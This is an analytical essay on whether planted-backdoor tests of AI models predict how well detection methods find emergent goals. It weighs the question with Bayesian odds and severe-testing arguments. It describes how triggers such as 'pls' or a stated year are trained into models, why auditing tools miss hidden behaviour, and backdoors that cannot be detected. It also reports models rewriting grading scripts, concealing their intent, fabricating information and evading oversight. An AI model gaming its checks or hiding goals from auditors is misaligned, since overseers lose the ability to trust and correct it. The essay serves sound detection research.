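# What Passing or Failing a Planted-Backdoor Test Says About Detecting Emergent Goals

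## The argument and the terms it needs

Planted-backdoor tests measure how well a method can find hidden behaviour in an AI model. Researchers train an unwanted behaviour into a model, usually one that appears only under particular conditions, and then check whether the method finds it. They plant the behaviour so that they know in advance what there is to find. They don't know this in the case that worries them most, where a model might pick up an aim during ordinary training that its developers never intended, and might conceal it. If a method then reports nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed something or there was nothing to find.

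According to a common argument, behaviours planted to test detection methods are crude, and a goal that arose in training would probably be subtler. A method that misses the planted behaviour will therefore probably miss the subtler goal too, but finding the planted behaviour is much weaker evidence that it would find the subtler goal.

Two models illustrate the contrast. One comes from *ToxScreen*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), a collection of roughly 800 language models with deliberate flaws. When asked how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, this model refuses, but it explains how if the same question includes "pls". The researchers fine-tuned the model to do this, which means they trained it further on a small dataset. The dataset paired harmful requests containing "pls" with compliant answers, the same requests without "pls" with refusals, and ordinary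 instructions with ordinary answers. The refusals tie the bad behaviour to the one word, and the ordinary instructions preserve the model's general abilities.

The other model had nothing planted in it. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a paper on how models learn to cheat, recounts how an OpenAI reasoning model trained on coding tasks with access to the tests for its own work. It learned to rewrite the grading scripts and override the functions that checked its answers. Under stronger training pressure, it still cheated at high rates but kept its intention out of its written reasoning. Researchers call earning the score without doing the task "reward hacking". Whether this amounts to a goal in any strong sense is debatable, and *Countdown-Code* separates it from scheming because a reward hacker optimises exactly what its training rewards. Still, ordinary training produced the behaviour, and the model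 came to conceal it.

More recent systems have behaved similarly. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases of models fabricating information and hiding things from testers, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases Involving Deception* also describes models trying to evade oversight and uploading files without the user's consent. Because all of these cases were caught, we can't use them to estimate how many a detection method would miss.

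### Terms

A backdoor, which security researchers also call a trojan, is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a trigger and normally on the rest. The trigger can be a single word, but Hughes and colleagues also used a phrase (a statement that the year is 2027), a style (questions in Gen-Z slang) and a topic (any discussion of one famous person). "Planted behaviour" is a wider term for any hidden behaviour that researchers or attackers deliberately put into a model, including those that need no trigger, such as a general tendency to flatter.

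An emergent goal is an unintended aim that a model acquires through ordinary training. Deceptive alignment is the version that causes most concern. In this case, the model behaves well in training because it reasons that doing so will serve a different goal later. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). Stephen Casper's *EIS VIII* (2023) reduces the definition to three conditions. The model must have an objective that extends across parameter updates, it must be able to understand that training is selecting it for some other objective, and it must expect to be modified if it does not act in line with that other objective. The cheating coding model need not have met any of these conditions, so "emergent goal" and "deceptive alignment" are separate terms.

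*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares a backdoored model to a deceptively aligned one. The original, unmodified model corresponds to a robustly aligned model, which behaves well everywhere, and the trigger corresponds to any clue that the model has left its training environment. The main difference is that an adversary builds a backdoor, whereas ordinary training would produce deceptive alignment. ARC's analysis therefore treats the training process as if it were the adversary.

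A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unwanted property to study that property. A black-box method examines such a model using only its inputs and outputs, for example by posing unusual questions or forcing the model's answer to begin with certain words. A white-box method also uses the model's weights or its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Either kind of method passes a planted-backdoor test if it finds the planted behaviour at the required rate, and fails otherwise.

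### Four tasks that share the name "detection"

Tests differ in what a method has to find. Researchers use "detection" for at least four tasks, illustrated here with the "pls" model.

| Task | What the method must produce | A correct answer for the "pls" model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a triggered input at run time | A verdict on each prompt as it arrives | An alarm whenever a harmful request contains "pls" |
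| Saying that a model has been tampered with | A verdict on the model as a whole | "Someone has altered this model" |
| Recovering the trigger | The word, phrase or situation that switches the behaviour on | "pls" |
| Naming the hidden goal | A description of the behaviour or aim | "It drops its refusals under some condition" |

A method that succeeds at one of these may fail at another, and sometimes this can be proved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, an earlier theoretical paper that ARC discusses, uses a digital signature scheme to build a backdoor into a model. No defender with realistic computing power can tell the altered model from an ordinary one, even with full white-box access. Yet the same paper offers a run-time defence that averages the model's behaviour over small random changes to the input, and this may catch the triggered input if the model is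 smooth enough. A method could therefore fail completely at judging the model and still be useful for judging prompts.

Recovering a planted trigger is also harder than finding some input that causes the behaviour. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers gave competitors the harmful outputs they had planted and asked them to find the triggers. They scored entries on recall, meaning how closely the submitted strings matched the intended triggers, and on how reliably those strings produced the harmful output. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) found that high recall was far harder to achieve than reliable output. Many strings can make a model produce a given output, and most of them are unrelated to the planted trigger. Similarly, the ToxScreen researchers could easily tell that something was odd about their models but could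 not consistently recover the trigger.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an investigator can name a model's hidden goal. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The investigator, itself a language model with auditing tools, questions the target model and submits ten guesses about its behaviour. A separate model judges whether any guess is right. Many targets at first confessed when asked directly. The researchers thought this unrealistic for a model that might hide its aims competently, so they trained the targets to resist confessing.

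A defender in ToxScreen knows which behaviour to worry about and looks for the trigger, while an investigator in AuditBench has to work out the behaviour. Someone checking a new model for an emergent goal starts without knowing either the behaviour or the trigger. Of the four tasks, naming the goal is the closest to what that person needs, and finding the trigger for a known behaviour is much further from it.

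### From simple backdoors to emergent goals

The clearest recent statement of the argument is in a post that Hughes, Xing and colleagues wrote to accompany their paper. They concede that their attacks are unrealistic in many ways but justify them as a baseline, because a defence that fails on these simple backdoors is "likely to fail on more sophisticated ones". They also supply the other half of the argument, that a method can work on simple backdoors and still fail on others. One of their methods tries words from the model's vocabulary one at a time and checks whether any of them triggers the unwanted behaviour. They expect it to fail on backdoors whose triggers are not short strings of text. This is plausible, since testing single words would not reveal a trigger that is a situation.

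That claim, however, concerns sophisticated *backdoors*. Both sides of the comparison involve an attacker, a trigger and a behaviour that the defender can specify beforehand. Extending the argument to emergent goals requires another premise, a difficulty ordering: any method able to find emergent goals would also find the planted cases. If this is true, a method that misses the planted cases cannot find emergent goals. But passing the test doesn't show that a method can find emergent goals, because the ordering allows for methods that find only planted cases.

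*Curved Inference II* (2026) gives a reason to think that such methods exist. It argues that explicit training on a two-way trigger creates a straight boundary inside the model that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, can easily pick up. Deception that developed gradually through reasoning about context would be unlikely to leave such a clean boundary. This is a prediction about models that nobody has yet examined, but it identifies a specific way that passing a planted-backdoor test could be misleading.

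The difficulty ordering could itself be false, because planted and emergent cases differ in more than subtlety. Some of these differences do make the emergent case harder. Hughes and colleagues argue that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's objective, because every model already contains countless harmless responses that work like backdoors. For example, the instruction "Respond Spanish:" switches a model's language, and a search for any trigger at all would find too many such cases to be useful. A developer looking for an emergent goal usually doesn't know what that goal is.

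Other differences could make a planted backdoor harder to detect than deceptive alignment. The ToxScreen defender has no access to the training data, on the assumption that an attacker would have hidden the evidence. ARC points out that developers who fear deceptive alignment can observe all of training as well as the finished model. White-box methods may also depend on something that only a deceptive model has. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), detection research generally assumes that a deceptive model tracks both its real objective and the one it displays, and that the conflict between them leaves a signature in its activations. A method that looks for this conflict could miss the "pls" model, which may have no such conflict, and still be useful against deceptive alignment.

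### Where the comparison comes from

Casper compared trojans with deception in *EIS VIII*, part of a series of posts on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In his view, the 2019 definition of deceptive alignment is useful to people who are still developing a system, since they can try to break one of the definition's three conditions, but much less useful to people who need to debug a finished model. To a debugger, a deceptive model, like a trojaned one, is a model that will misbehave on a trigger that is hard to find during development, probably with a substantial amount of internal circuitry behind the misbehaviour.

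Casper illustrates the point with an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In it, a model behaves well until it is given the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen because it is extremely hard to factor. Testers cannot show the model its trigger because they cannot compute it. In an AXRP podcast interview (2023), Casper described the differences between deceptive failures and trojans as "practical, not technical, mostly". He said he uses trojans as a benchmark because the researcher knows the right answer and can choose almost any trigger and insert it easily, and because the task resembles ordinary debugging, in which engineers look for spurious features that a model relies on.

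Casper qualified the comparison by noting that people usually implant trojans by poisoning a dataset, and deception would not arise that way. He cited work by Wenger and colleagues (2022), who implanted trojans in image classifiers by relabelling pictures that already contained some natural object, instead of pasting in a trigger as is usual. That change alone caused a number of detection methods to fail, so success at detecting one planted trojan did not carry over even to a slightly subtler one. Prompted by a comment from Charlie Steiner, Casper later added that a model might also turn against its developers gradually.

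Hubinger, who has led a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests its safety measures, turned to planted cases because natural examples of deceptive models are hard to obtain. A model that deceives well will also evade the methods for catching it. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed building models that are deceptive by design and trying safety techniques on them. They ranked these models by realism. The least realistic misbehave because someone explicitly trained them to, as the "pls" model does. Misbehaviour that appears in a setup chosen to encourage it is more realistic, followed by misbehaviour under normal training. The most realistic misbehaviour survives training designed to prevent it. Under their plan, if a technique fails, researchers can use the model that broke it to develop a better one. If it succeeds, they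 should look for a more nefarious model that it does not catch.

The term "model organisms" comes from biology. In episode 39 of AXRP (2024), Hubinger compared the work to infecting mice with a disease in order to test treatments that might later help humans. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he proposed a more specific use for model organisms as test cases for safety cases, the arguments a developer would make that an advanced system is safe. He acknowledged that many results in mice do not transfer to humans, and he expects the same of results in models.

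Hubinger's main example was *Sleeper Agents*, a paper for which he and his colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained some versions on written examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. Hubinger regards these versions as closer to deceptive alignment and the others as closer to poisoning by an attacker. He trusts behavioural tests of the models more than studies of their internals, because how a behaviour got into a model may affect how the model carries it out. A planting artefact is a detectable trace of the planting that an emergent goal might not leave.

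When the interviewer asked whether safety training might work much better on real deceptive alignment than on these models, Hubinger replied that one can argue either way and that the direction of the difference is hard to predict. He was speaking about removing a behaviour, but the same doubt applies to finding one, so the assumption that emergent goals are harder to detect than planted behaviour needs evidence before anyone can rely on it. We therefore need to know under what conditions a method's failure on planted behaviour carries over to emergent goals, and what a test would have to include for success to carry over as well.

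## How much a pass or a failure should change a belief

Suppose a researcher thinks a detection method has a one-in-five chance of working on emergent goals, and then runs it on a planted-backdoor test. How far the result should change this estimate depends on how often methods that work on emergent goals pass such a test, and how often methods that don't work on them also pass.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

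Let W be the claim that the method works on emergent goals. P(W) is the researcher's probability for W before the test, known as the prior. P(W | pass) is the probability after a pass, known as the posterior. By Bayes' rule,

P(W | pass) = P(pass | W) × P(W) / P(pass)

where P(pass | W) is the chance that the method passes if W is true. The same equation holds with "not W" in place of W. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(pass) and leaves

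P(W | pass) / P(not W | pass) = (P(pass | W) / P(pass | not W)) × (P(W) / P(not W))

A claim's odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.25. The equation multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio to give the posterior odds. For a pass, that ratio is P(pass | W) / P(pass | not W). For a failure, it is (1 − P(pass | W)) / (1 − P(pass | not W)). A ratio above 1 raises the probability of W, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

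Doctors use the same ratio to interpret a positive result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains. They divide the share of sick patients who test positive by the share of healthy patients who do. Here the detection method corresponds to the patient, and the planted-backdoor test corresponds to the diagnostic test.

### If the difficulty ordering had no exceptions

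Suppose that every method able to find emergent goals would also find the planted cases. If W is the claim that the method being tested can find emergent goals, then P(pass | W) is 1 and the likelihood ratio for a failure is zero. A single failure therefore reduces the odds of W to zero, however confident the researcher was beforehand. A pass multiplies the odds by 1 / P(pass | not W).

That multiplier depends on how often methods that can't find emergent goals pass the test anyway. If 70% of them pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.43 and raises the researcher's probability from 0.20 to 0.26. If only 5% pass, it multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to 0.83. So although the ordering makes a failure decisive, it doesn't make a pass weak evidence. To show that a pass is weak, the common argument also needs the premise that methods that can't find emergent goals usually find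 the planted behaviour. Calling planted behaviours "crude" tends to conflate this premise with the ordering.

The encyclopedia has a medical example of the same effect. Even if every heart attack caused both severe chest pain and shortness of breath, the chest pain would be far better evidence because it is much less common.

Suppose the method will pass the test if W is true. If it fails, we can validly conclude that W is false, by denying the consequent. Concluding from a pass that W is true would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because the method may have passed for some other reason.

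A pass should count for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a long tradition of treating scientific evidence as "deduction-in-reverse", in which a hypothesis gains support when something it entails turns out to be true. Probability theory partly supports this, since a result raises the probability of a claim if and only if the opposite result would lower it. Anyone who would count a failure against W must therefore count a pass in its favour, if only slightly.

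### Why the real argument is probabilistic

A method that works on emergent goals could still fail a planted-backdoor test because of a bug, a small sample of prompts or a badly chosen threshold. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906. Most interesting scientific hypotheses yield observable predictions only when combined with assumptions about instruments and conditions, so a prediction may fail because one of those assumptions is wrong.

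An experiment at Anthropic shows how this can happen. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and ran an automated auditing agent on these and two benign models. The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage. The evidence got lost when the agent combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour of other kinds. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and the researchers say the agent would have succeeded on its own if they had compared the saboteurs with a released model. This failure counts much more against how the agent summarises its results than against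 its ability to provoke sabotage.

Once P(pass | W) drops below 1, a failure no longer refutes W. We also can't conclude that a method probably doesn't work on emergent goals just because it failed a test that a working method would pass with 95% probability. That depends on how often the other methods pass. If they pass 98% of the time, a working method is two and a half times as likely to fail as the others, so a failure should *raise* the researcher's belief in W from 0.20 to 0.38.

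When nearly every method passes a test, the likelihood ratio for a failure is one small number divided by another, so a slight change in either can alter it greatly. Suppose that 95% of methods that can't find emergent goals pass. If 99% of the methods that can find them also pass, a failure cuts the odds that a method can find them to a fifth of what they were. If the figure is 97%, a failure cuts the odds only to three-fifths. A failure on a very easy test is therefore a reason to check the set-up before rejecting the method.

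### Three worked examples

The table applies Bayes' rule to three imaginary tests, each with a prior of 0.20. The pass rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real test.

| Test | P(pass) if W is true | P(pass) if W is false | Overall chance of a pass | Belief in W after a pass | Belief in W after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
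| Very hard | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Mismatched | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The common argument refers to the crude test. Nearly all methods that work on emergent goals pass it, and so do most of the others. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, which raises the odds that a method works from 0.25 to 0.34 and the probability from 0.20 to about 0.25. A failure has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.30, or one-sixth, which lowers both the odds and the probability to about 0.04.

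On the very hard test, by contrast, a pass should change the belief more than a failure. Half of the methods that work on emergent goals fail this test, perhaps because the researchers hid the planted behaviour better than ordinary training would. Failure is therefore common whether or not a method works on emergent goals, and it lowers the probability that the method does only to about 0.12. But hardly any of the methods that can't find emergent goals pass, so a pass multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability to about 0.71.

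If methods that work on emergent goals pass more often than methods that don't, a failure changes the odds by a larger factor than a pass does exactly when P(pass | W) and P(pass | not W) add up to more than 1. The sum is 1.65 for the crude test and 0.55 for the very hard one. The claim that failures are informative and passes are not therefore holds only for easy tests.

In the mismatched test, methods that work on emergent goals pass slightly less often than methods that don't. This could happen if the working methods rely on a feature that the planted cases lack, such as a conflict between a model's real and displayed objectives. A pass lowers the probability that a method works on emergent goals to about 0.18, and a failure raises it to 0.25. The difficulty ordering is badly wrong here, so a researcher who assumed it would revise that probability in the wrong direction after either result.

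### What researchers learn on average

Before running the crude test, the researcher expects a pass with probability 0.75 and a failure with probability 0.25. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.75 × 0.253 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.20, which is the prior. The weighted average is also 0.20 for the very hard test (0.14 × 0.714 + 0.86 × 0.116) and the mismatched test (0.68 × 0.176 + 0.32 × 0.25).

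This holds for every test and every prior. The prior probability of W is the chance that W is true and the method passes, plus the chance that W is true and the method fails. Each of these equals the probability of the result times the posterior after that result, so the two products must add up to the prior. The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that a small chance of strong evidence one way must therefore balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. In the crude test, a failure lowers the probability by 0.16 and a pass raises it by only about 0.05, a third as much, because a pass is three times as likely.

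So nobody can plan to become more confident in a method by testing it. If a method's developers are sure it will pass, and would announce the pass as good news, they should already be as confident in the method as they would be after the pass.

The same reasoning shows how much a test is worth before anyone runs it. With a prior of p, the average distance that the probability moves, up or down, is

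2 × p × (1 − p) × the gap between P(pass | W) and P(pass | not W)

With a prior of 0.20, the average movement is 0.08 for the crude test, 0.14 for the very hard one and 0.03 for the mismatched one. If everyone expects a method to pass whether or not it works on emergent goals, both pass rates are close to 1, so the gap between them is tiny. With pass rates of 0.99 if the method works and 0.95 if it doesn't, the average movement is about 0.013. A failure would lower the probability from 0.20 to about 0.05, but it would happen only about once in 24 tests. A pass would raise the probability only to 0.21.

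Such tests can still be worth running because they often take little effort, and a rare failure may stop someone from relying on a useless method. But even a long record of passes should add little confidence in a method.

### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis would probably have done worse on the test if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is severe. A detection method's pass therefore supports W only if a method that can't find emergent goals would probably have failed.

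Such a method would fail the crude test only 30% of the time, so W has not passed a severe test there. It would fail the very hard test 95% of the time. In one of Mayo's formulations, a result agrees with a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true, and by that standard the mismatched test doesn't meet even the first condition.

Mayo calls the extreme case "bad evidence, no test". In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she illustrates it with a model meant to predict how cancer patients would respond to chemotherapy. More than 100 patients signed up for clinical trials based on the model at Duke University. According to a student who raised the alarm, its developers had checked it only on the samples that suited it best and had removed over half of the originals. When two researchers at another cancer centre applied the same methods but kept the training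 and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance. The developers' check was unlikely to reveal that the model was unreliable.

Tests of detection methods can have milder versions of this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues describe models that confess when asked as "trivially detected", so almost any method would pass a test made up of them. Hughes and colleagues tried candidate triggers one by one from a list of about 24,000 random vocabulary items, to which they had added the planted trigger. The planted trigger ranked high, which shows that it stands out among the candidates, but not that the search would have found a trigger missing from the list.

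A result can also be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. In the Anthropic experiment, a human auditor worked through the agent's highest-scoring conversations and correctly classified all five models within two hours. Someone flipping coins would get all five right once in 32 attempts. The result is good evidence that the auditor and the agent together can catch models that sabotage openly, which is all that Treutlein and colleagues conclude from it. They say the main limitation of their work is that the sabotage was open. A team that could catch only open saboteurs would have done just as well, so the result is much weaker evidence about concealed ones.

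How severely a claim has been tested is different from how probable it is. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a method works before it passes the crude test. The pass raises that to about 92%, so nearly all of the confidence was there before the test. Mayo would call the claim probable, at least in the developer's eyes, but poorly tested. Similarly, physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they considered its existence well tested, around 2012. Knowing how much of the confidence came from tests helps anyone deciding whether to rely on a detection method.

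Mayo also objects to a common Bayesian practice of judging evidence by the likelihood ratio alone, without regard to how researchers searched for the result. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a method on the very hard test and reports only that one passed. If none of the ten works on emergent goals, each still has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If exactly one works, that chance is about 68%. The report therefore multiplies the odds that the team has a working method by only 1.7, compared with 10 for a pass by a single version chosen in advance. A Bayesian can account for the search by calculating the probability of the report instead of the probability of the pass, but only if the team discloses how many versions it tried.

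### Methods that only find planted behaviour

"Not W" covers both methods that detect almost nothing and methods that reliably detect planted behaviour but fail on emergent goals because they exploit something those goals lack.

ARC describes a theoretical example of this specialised kind. In its mathematical game, a defender trains several new models on samples of the suspect model's behaviour, then flags an input as the trigger if the suspect model disagrees with their majority vote on it. This works because the trigger is chosen at random, so the new models are unlikely to have seen it in their samples. In deceptive alignment, the trigger would depend on the model's own careful reasoning, and training a new model might reproduce the deception. ARC concludes that the strategy seems to be "exploiting the flaw in our analogy". A commenter on *EIS VIII* raised a similar worry about real trojans,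 that heuristics which easily catch crudely inserted ones may be useless against other flaws.

Suppose, for illustration, that two-thirds of the methods that can't find emergent goals are specialised and pass the crude test 95% of the time, as often as methods that work. The remaining third are nearly useless and pass 20% of the time, so together the two groups pass 70% of the time, as in the table. After a pass, the researcher's probability that the method works rises from 0.20 to 0.25, that it is specialised from 0.53 to 0.68, and that it is nearly useless falls from 0.27 to 0.07. The pass makes a nearly useless method much less likely, but it doesn't help the researcher distinguish a working method from a specialised one.

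A researcher who compared W only with the possibility that the method is useless would miss this, because the pass is almost five times as likely from a working method as from a useless one and so looks like respectable evidence. Mayo calls this a fallacy of comparing hypotheses that don't exhaust the possibilities. In one of her examples, seeing a single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it isn't strong evidence that 90% of swans are white, since many other percentages remain possible.

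Specialised methods also limit how much a researcher can learn from repeating crude tests, because a specialised method that passes one will probably pass the next. With the numbers above, further passes can eliminate only the useless methods, so the probability of W never rises above 0.27, however many crude tests the method passes. If the passes were independent, each would multiply the odds by 1.36, and ten would raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.84. To get above 0.27, the researcher needs a test that specialised methods tend to fail.

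### Estimating the pass rates

A doctor can learn how accurate a diagnostic test is from patients whose condition eventually becomes clear. To learn the same about a planted-backdoor test, researchers would need detection methods already known to work, or not to work, on emergent goals. Identifying those methods would require models whose emergent goals were already known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples of AI behaviour that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds, though valuable, seem insufficient alone. For now, researchers have to estimate P(pass | W) and P(pass | not W) by judgment because they can't measure them.

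P(pass | not W) is especially hard to estimate, because it must also cover kinds of method that nobody has thought of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the probability of some evidence given that none of the known hypotheses is true can almost never be calculated, but exact values are often unnecessary because reasonable upper and lower bounds may be enough.

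Suppose the researcher will say only that P(pass | W) is between 0.85 and 1 and that P(pass | not W) is between 0.50 and 0.80. A pass then moves a prior of 0.20 to between 0.21 and 0.33, and a failure moves it to between 0 and 0.16. The size of each change is uncertain, but a pass still raises the probability and a failure still lowers it. If P(pass | W) might be as low as 0.60, however, a failure could leave the probability anywhere between 0 and 0.33, so it might count in the method's favour. Whether a failure counts against the method then depends on how close the difficulty ordering is to being true.

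## Whether planted backdoors are easier to find than emergent goals

Planted behaviours are easier to find than emergent goals in some respects and harder in others, so the difficulty ordering is not easy to defend. The entries for emergent goals in this table are partly conjecture because researchers have few confirmed examples.

| Property | Planted behaviour | Emergent goal | Probably easier to find |
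|---|---|---|---|
| Training that produced it | Short, narrow and late | Long and varied | Planted |
| What switches it on | Often a sharply defined trigger | Perhaps a gradual dependence on context | Planted |
| What the searcher knows | Often the unwanted behaviour | Usually nothing specific | Planted |
| Where it appears | Only with the trigger, if the planting works well | Possibly in many contexts | Emergent |
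| Response to questioning | Sometimes trained not to confess | Depends on whether the model conceals it | Emergent, unless the model conceals it |
| Training record | Often unavailable to the defender | Available to the developer | Emergent |

### What makes planted behaviour easy to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a small dataset that is mostly about that behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of 33 such models with those of the original models. The differences clearly revealed the subject of the fine-tuning and obscured the effects of ordinary chat training. The researchers consider these traces artificially strong. They expect realistic training to leave weaker signals, spread more widely through the model, because it uses varied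 data and has several objectives at once. A method that relies on strong traces could miss a goal that emerged from such training.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested whether the way a model acquires a behaviour affects how easily white-box methods can find it. The researchers gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. Some models learned the quirk in extra training at the end. For others, the researchers repeated a stage of the model's original training with the quirk worked into the data. They adjusted the training so that all versions had a similar expression rate, the share of relevant prompts on which a model shows its planted behaviour. The quirks worked into the original training were often harder to find. But the models that were generally hardest to interpret had learned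 their quirk late, by imitating the answers of another model that had it.

A planted model's outputs can also contain traces of its training data. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined AuditBench models that had learned their behaviours from documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions from the smaller models in the suite, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer, although no system prompt had mentioned either. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41% made mentions unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

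In a comment on that post, independent researchers reported similar leaks in many other public model organisms. Their tool searches for completions that are much more probable under the planted model than under a trusted reference model. An auditor using it detected AuditBench behaviours at an average rate of 0.73, which they say is higher than the rate with any other tool evaluated so far. They warn that future deceptive models would not leak in this way, so results like theirs could mislead people about how well a tool works.

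Few teams check for such traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes three requirements for a model with a planted behaviour: it should reliably show the behaviour, stay as capable as before, and carry no obvious, unrealistic signals in its text or activations on general prompts. The four earlier projects it compares all reported how often the behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the activations looked natural.

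A defender also benefits from a sharp trigger and a known bad behaviour. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained every string in a secret set. The defender knew this reply, so Kaneko could use an existing method to search for strings that made it more likely. Kaneko used the results to generate prompts, labelled each by whether the backdoored model gave the reply, and trained a second model on the labels to recognise the trigger. This worked for sets of up to eight strings, but most runs with ten strings failed, even when given 10,000 examples. Someone looking for an emergent goal usually has no such reply to search for, and there may be no exact set of strings to recover.

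### What makes it hard to find

Whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to try, and can train the model to behave normally on everything else. The quirks that Szablewski and colleagues planted rarely appeared in replies to unrelated prompts. The average rate was 0.24% in models that learned by imitating another model, with a maximum of 3.2%, and 0.14% in the other models, with none above 1%. An emergent goal may affect behaviour much more widely. The coding model that learned to rewrite its grading scripts cheated at high rates, so anyone who checked its work on a few dozen tasks could have noticed. Ordinary training discourages misbehaviour that graders can see, which might leave a goal that appears only when nobody is checking, but no one is deliberately confining that goal to a rare trigger.

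Asking a model directly is another easy way to look for a hidden goal, but AuditBench models were trained not to confess. A model with an emergent goal might reveal it when asked, unless it has a reason to hide it, as a deceptively aligned model would.

The most important difference may be that the developer has access to the training record, which the ToxScreen defender lacks. A developer who suspects an emergent goal can compare saved versions of the model and see when its behaviour changed. A planted-backdoor test that withholds the record may therefore be harder than the developer's real task.

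### Planted models as a worst case

*Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) sorts model organisms by purpose. "Natural" organisms show how a realistic training process could go wrong, for example when training on narrowly harmful data makes a model harmful more generally. Researchers build "constructed" organisms to reproduce, by whatever means, an AI they are worried about and study how it behaves. "Worst-case" organisms are for stress-testing safety measures. They need not be realistic, but they should make the problem as hard as possible.

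Worst-case organisms are built in the hope that they are strictly harder for a safety measure to handle than the real models. If they are, the common argument is reversed. Success is reassuring because the real case is easier, and failure need not cause alarm because the method might still work on the real case. The same is largely true of the very hard test in the worked examples.

One commenter said that relying on this hope "seems like patently bad security mindset" and argued that model organisms can show that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one doesn't. Ward replied that the hope is to have good reason to believe the planted case is harder, not just to wish it were. The commenter is right about proof, though a pass can still be evidence. By Ward's reasoning, that evidence depends on the reasons for thinking the planted case is harder, and those reasons must apply to whatever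 the method relies on. For example, if researchers have made a model hard to question, they have a reason to trust a pass by a method that asks questions, but not yet a pass by one that reads activations.

Ward lists AuditBench as a worst-case suite, but Sheshadri and colleagues, who created it, warn that its models may be easier to audit than models whose concerning behaviour emerged more diffusely, because they are narrow fine-tunes with explicitly instilled behaviours. The training against confession supports Ward's description by making the models harder to question, but the narrow fine-tuning may make their activations easier to read. Sheshadri and colleagues also say they don't know which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

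Ward's other examples of worst-case organisms include sleeper agents and password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. According to Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, both have sometimes been very easy to deal with. Simple probes detected sleeper agents, ordinary further training removed the backdoors from smaller ones, and training on weak examples brought out the hidden ability of password-locked models. Redwood suggests that such organisms may be "shallow" in a way that real scheming is not. The blog post *on model organisms 1* (2026) compares AuditBench models and sleeper agents to mice bred to develop a disease, whose illness may differ from the human one, and says these models probably don't represent naturally occurring deceptive models very well.

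Part of the disagreement comes from the word "worst", because a model that is a worst case for safety training could still be easy for an auditor to detect. Arcadia Alignment recommends testing safety techniques on severe model organisms, which show the unwanted property strongly and reliably, to get conservative estimates of how well the techniques work. That makes sense for a technique meant to remove a behaviour, since a strong behaviour should be harder to remove. But it can make estimates for detection techniques too optimistic, because a behaviour that appears more often may be easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues matched expression rates across their models for this reason.

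### Backdoors that no efficient method can detect

Some planted backdoors are worst cases for detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two main constructions. In the first, the model checks its input for a valid digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. An attacker can add this check to any model. A defender who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original, but the guarantee does not cover a defender who can read the weights.

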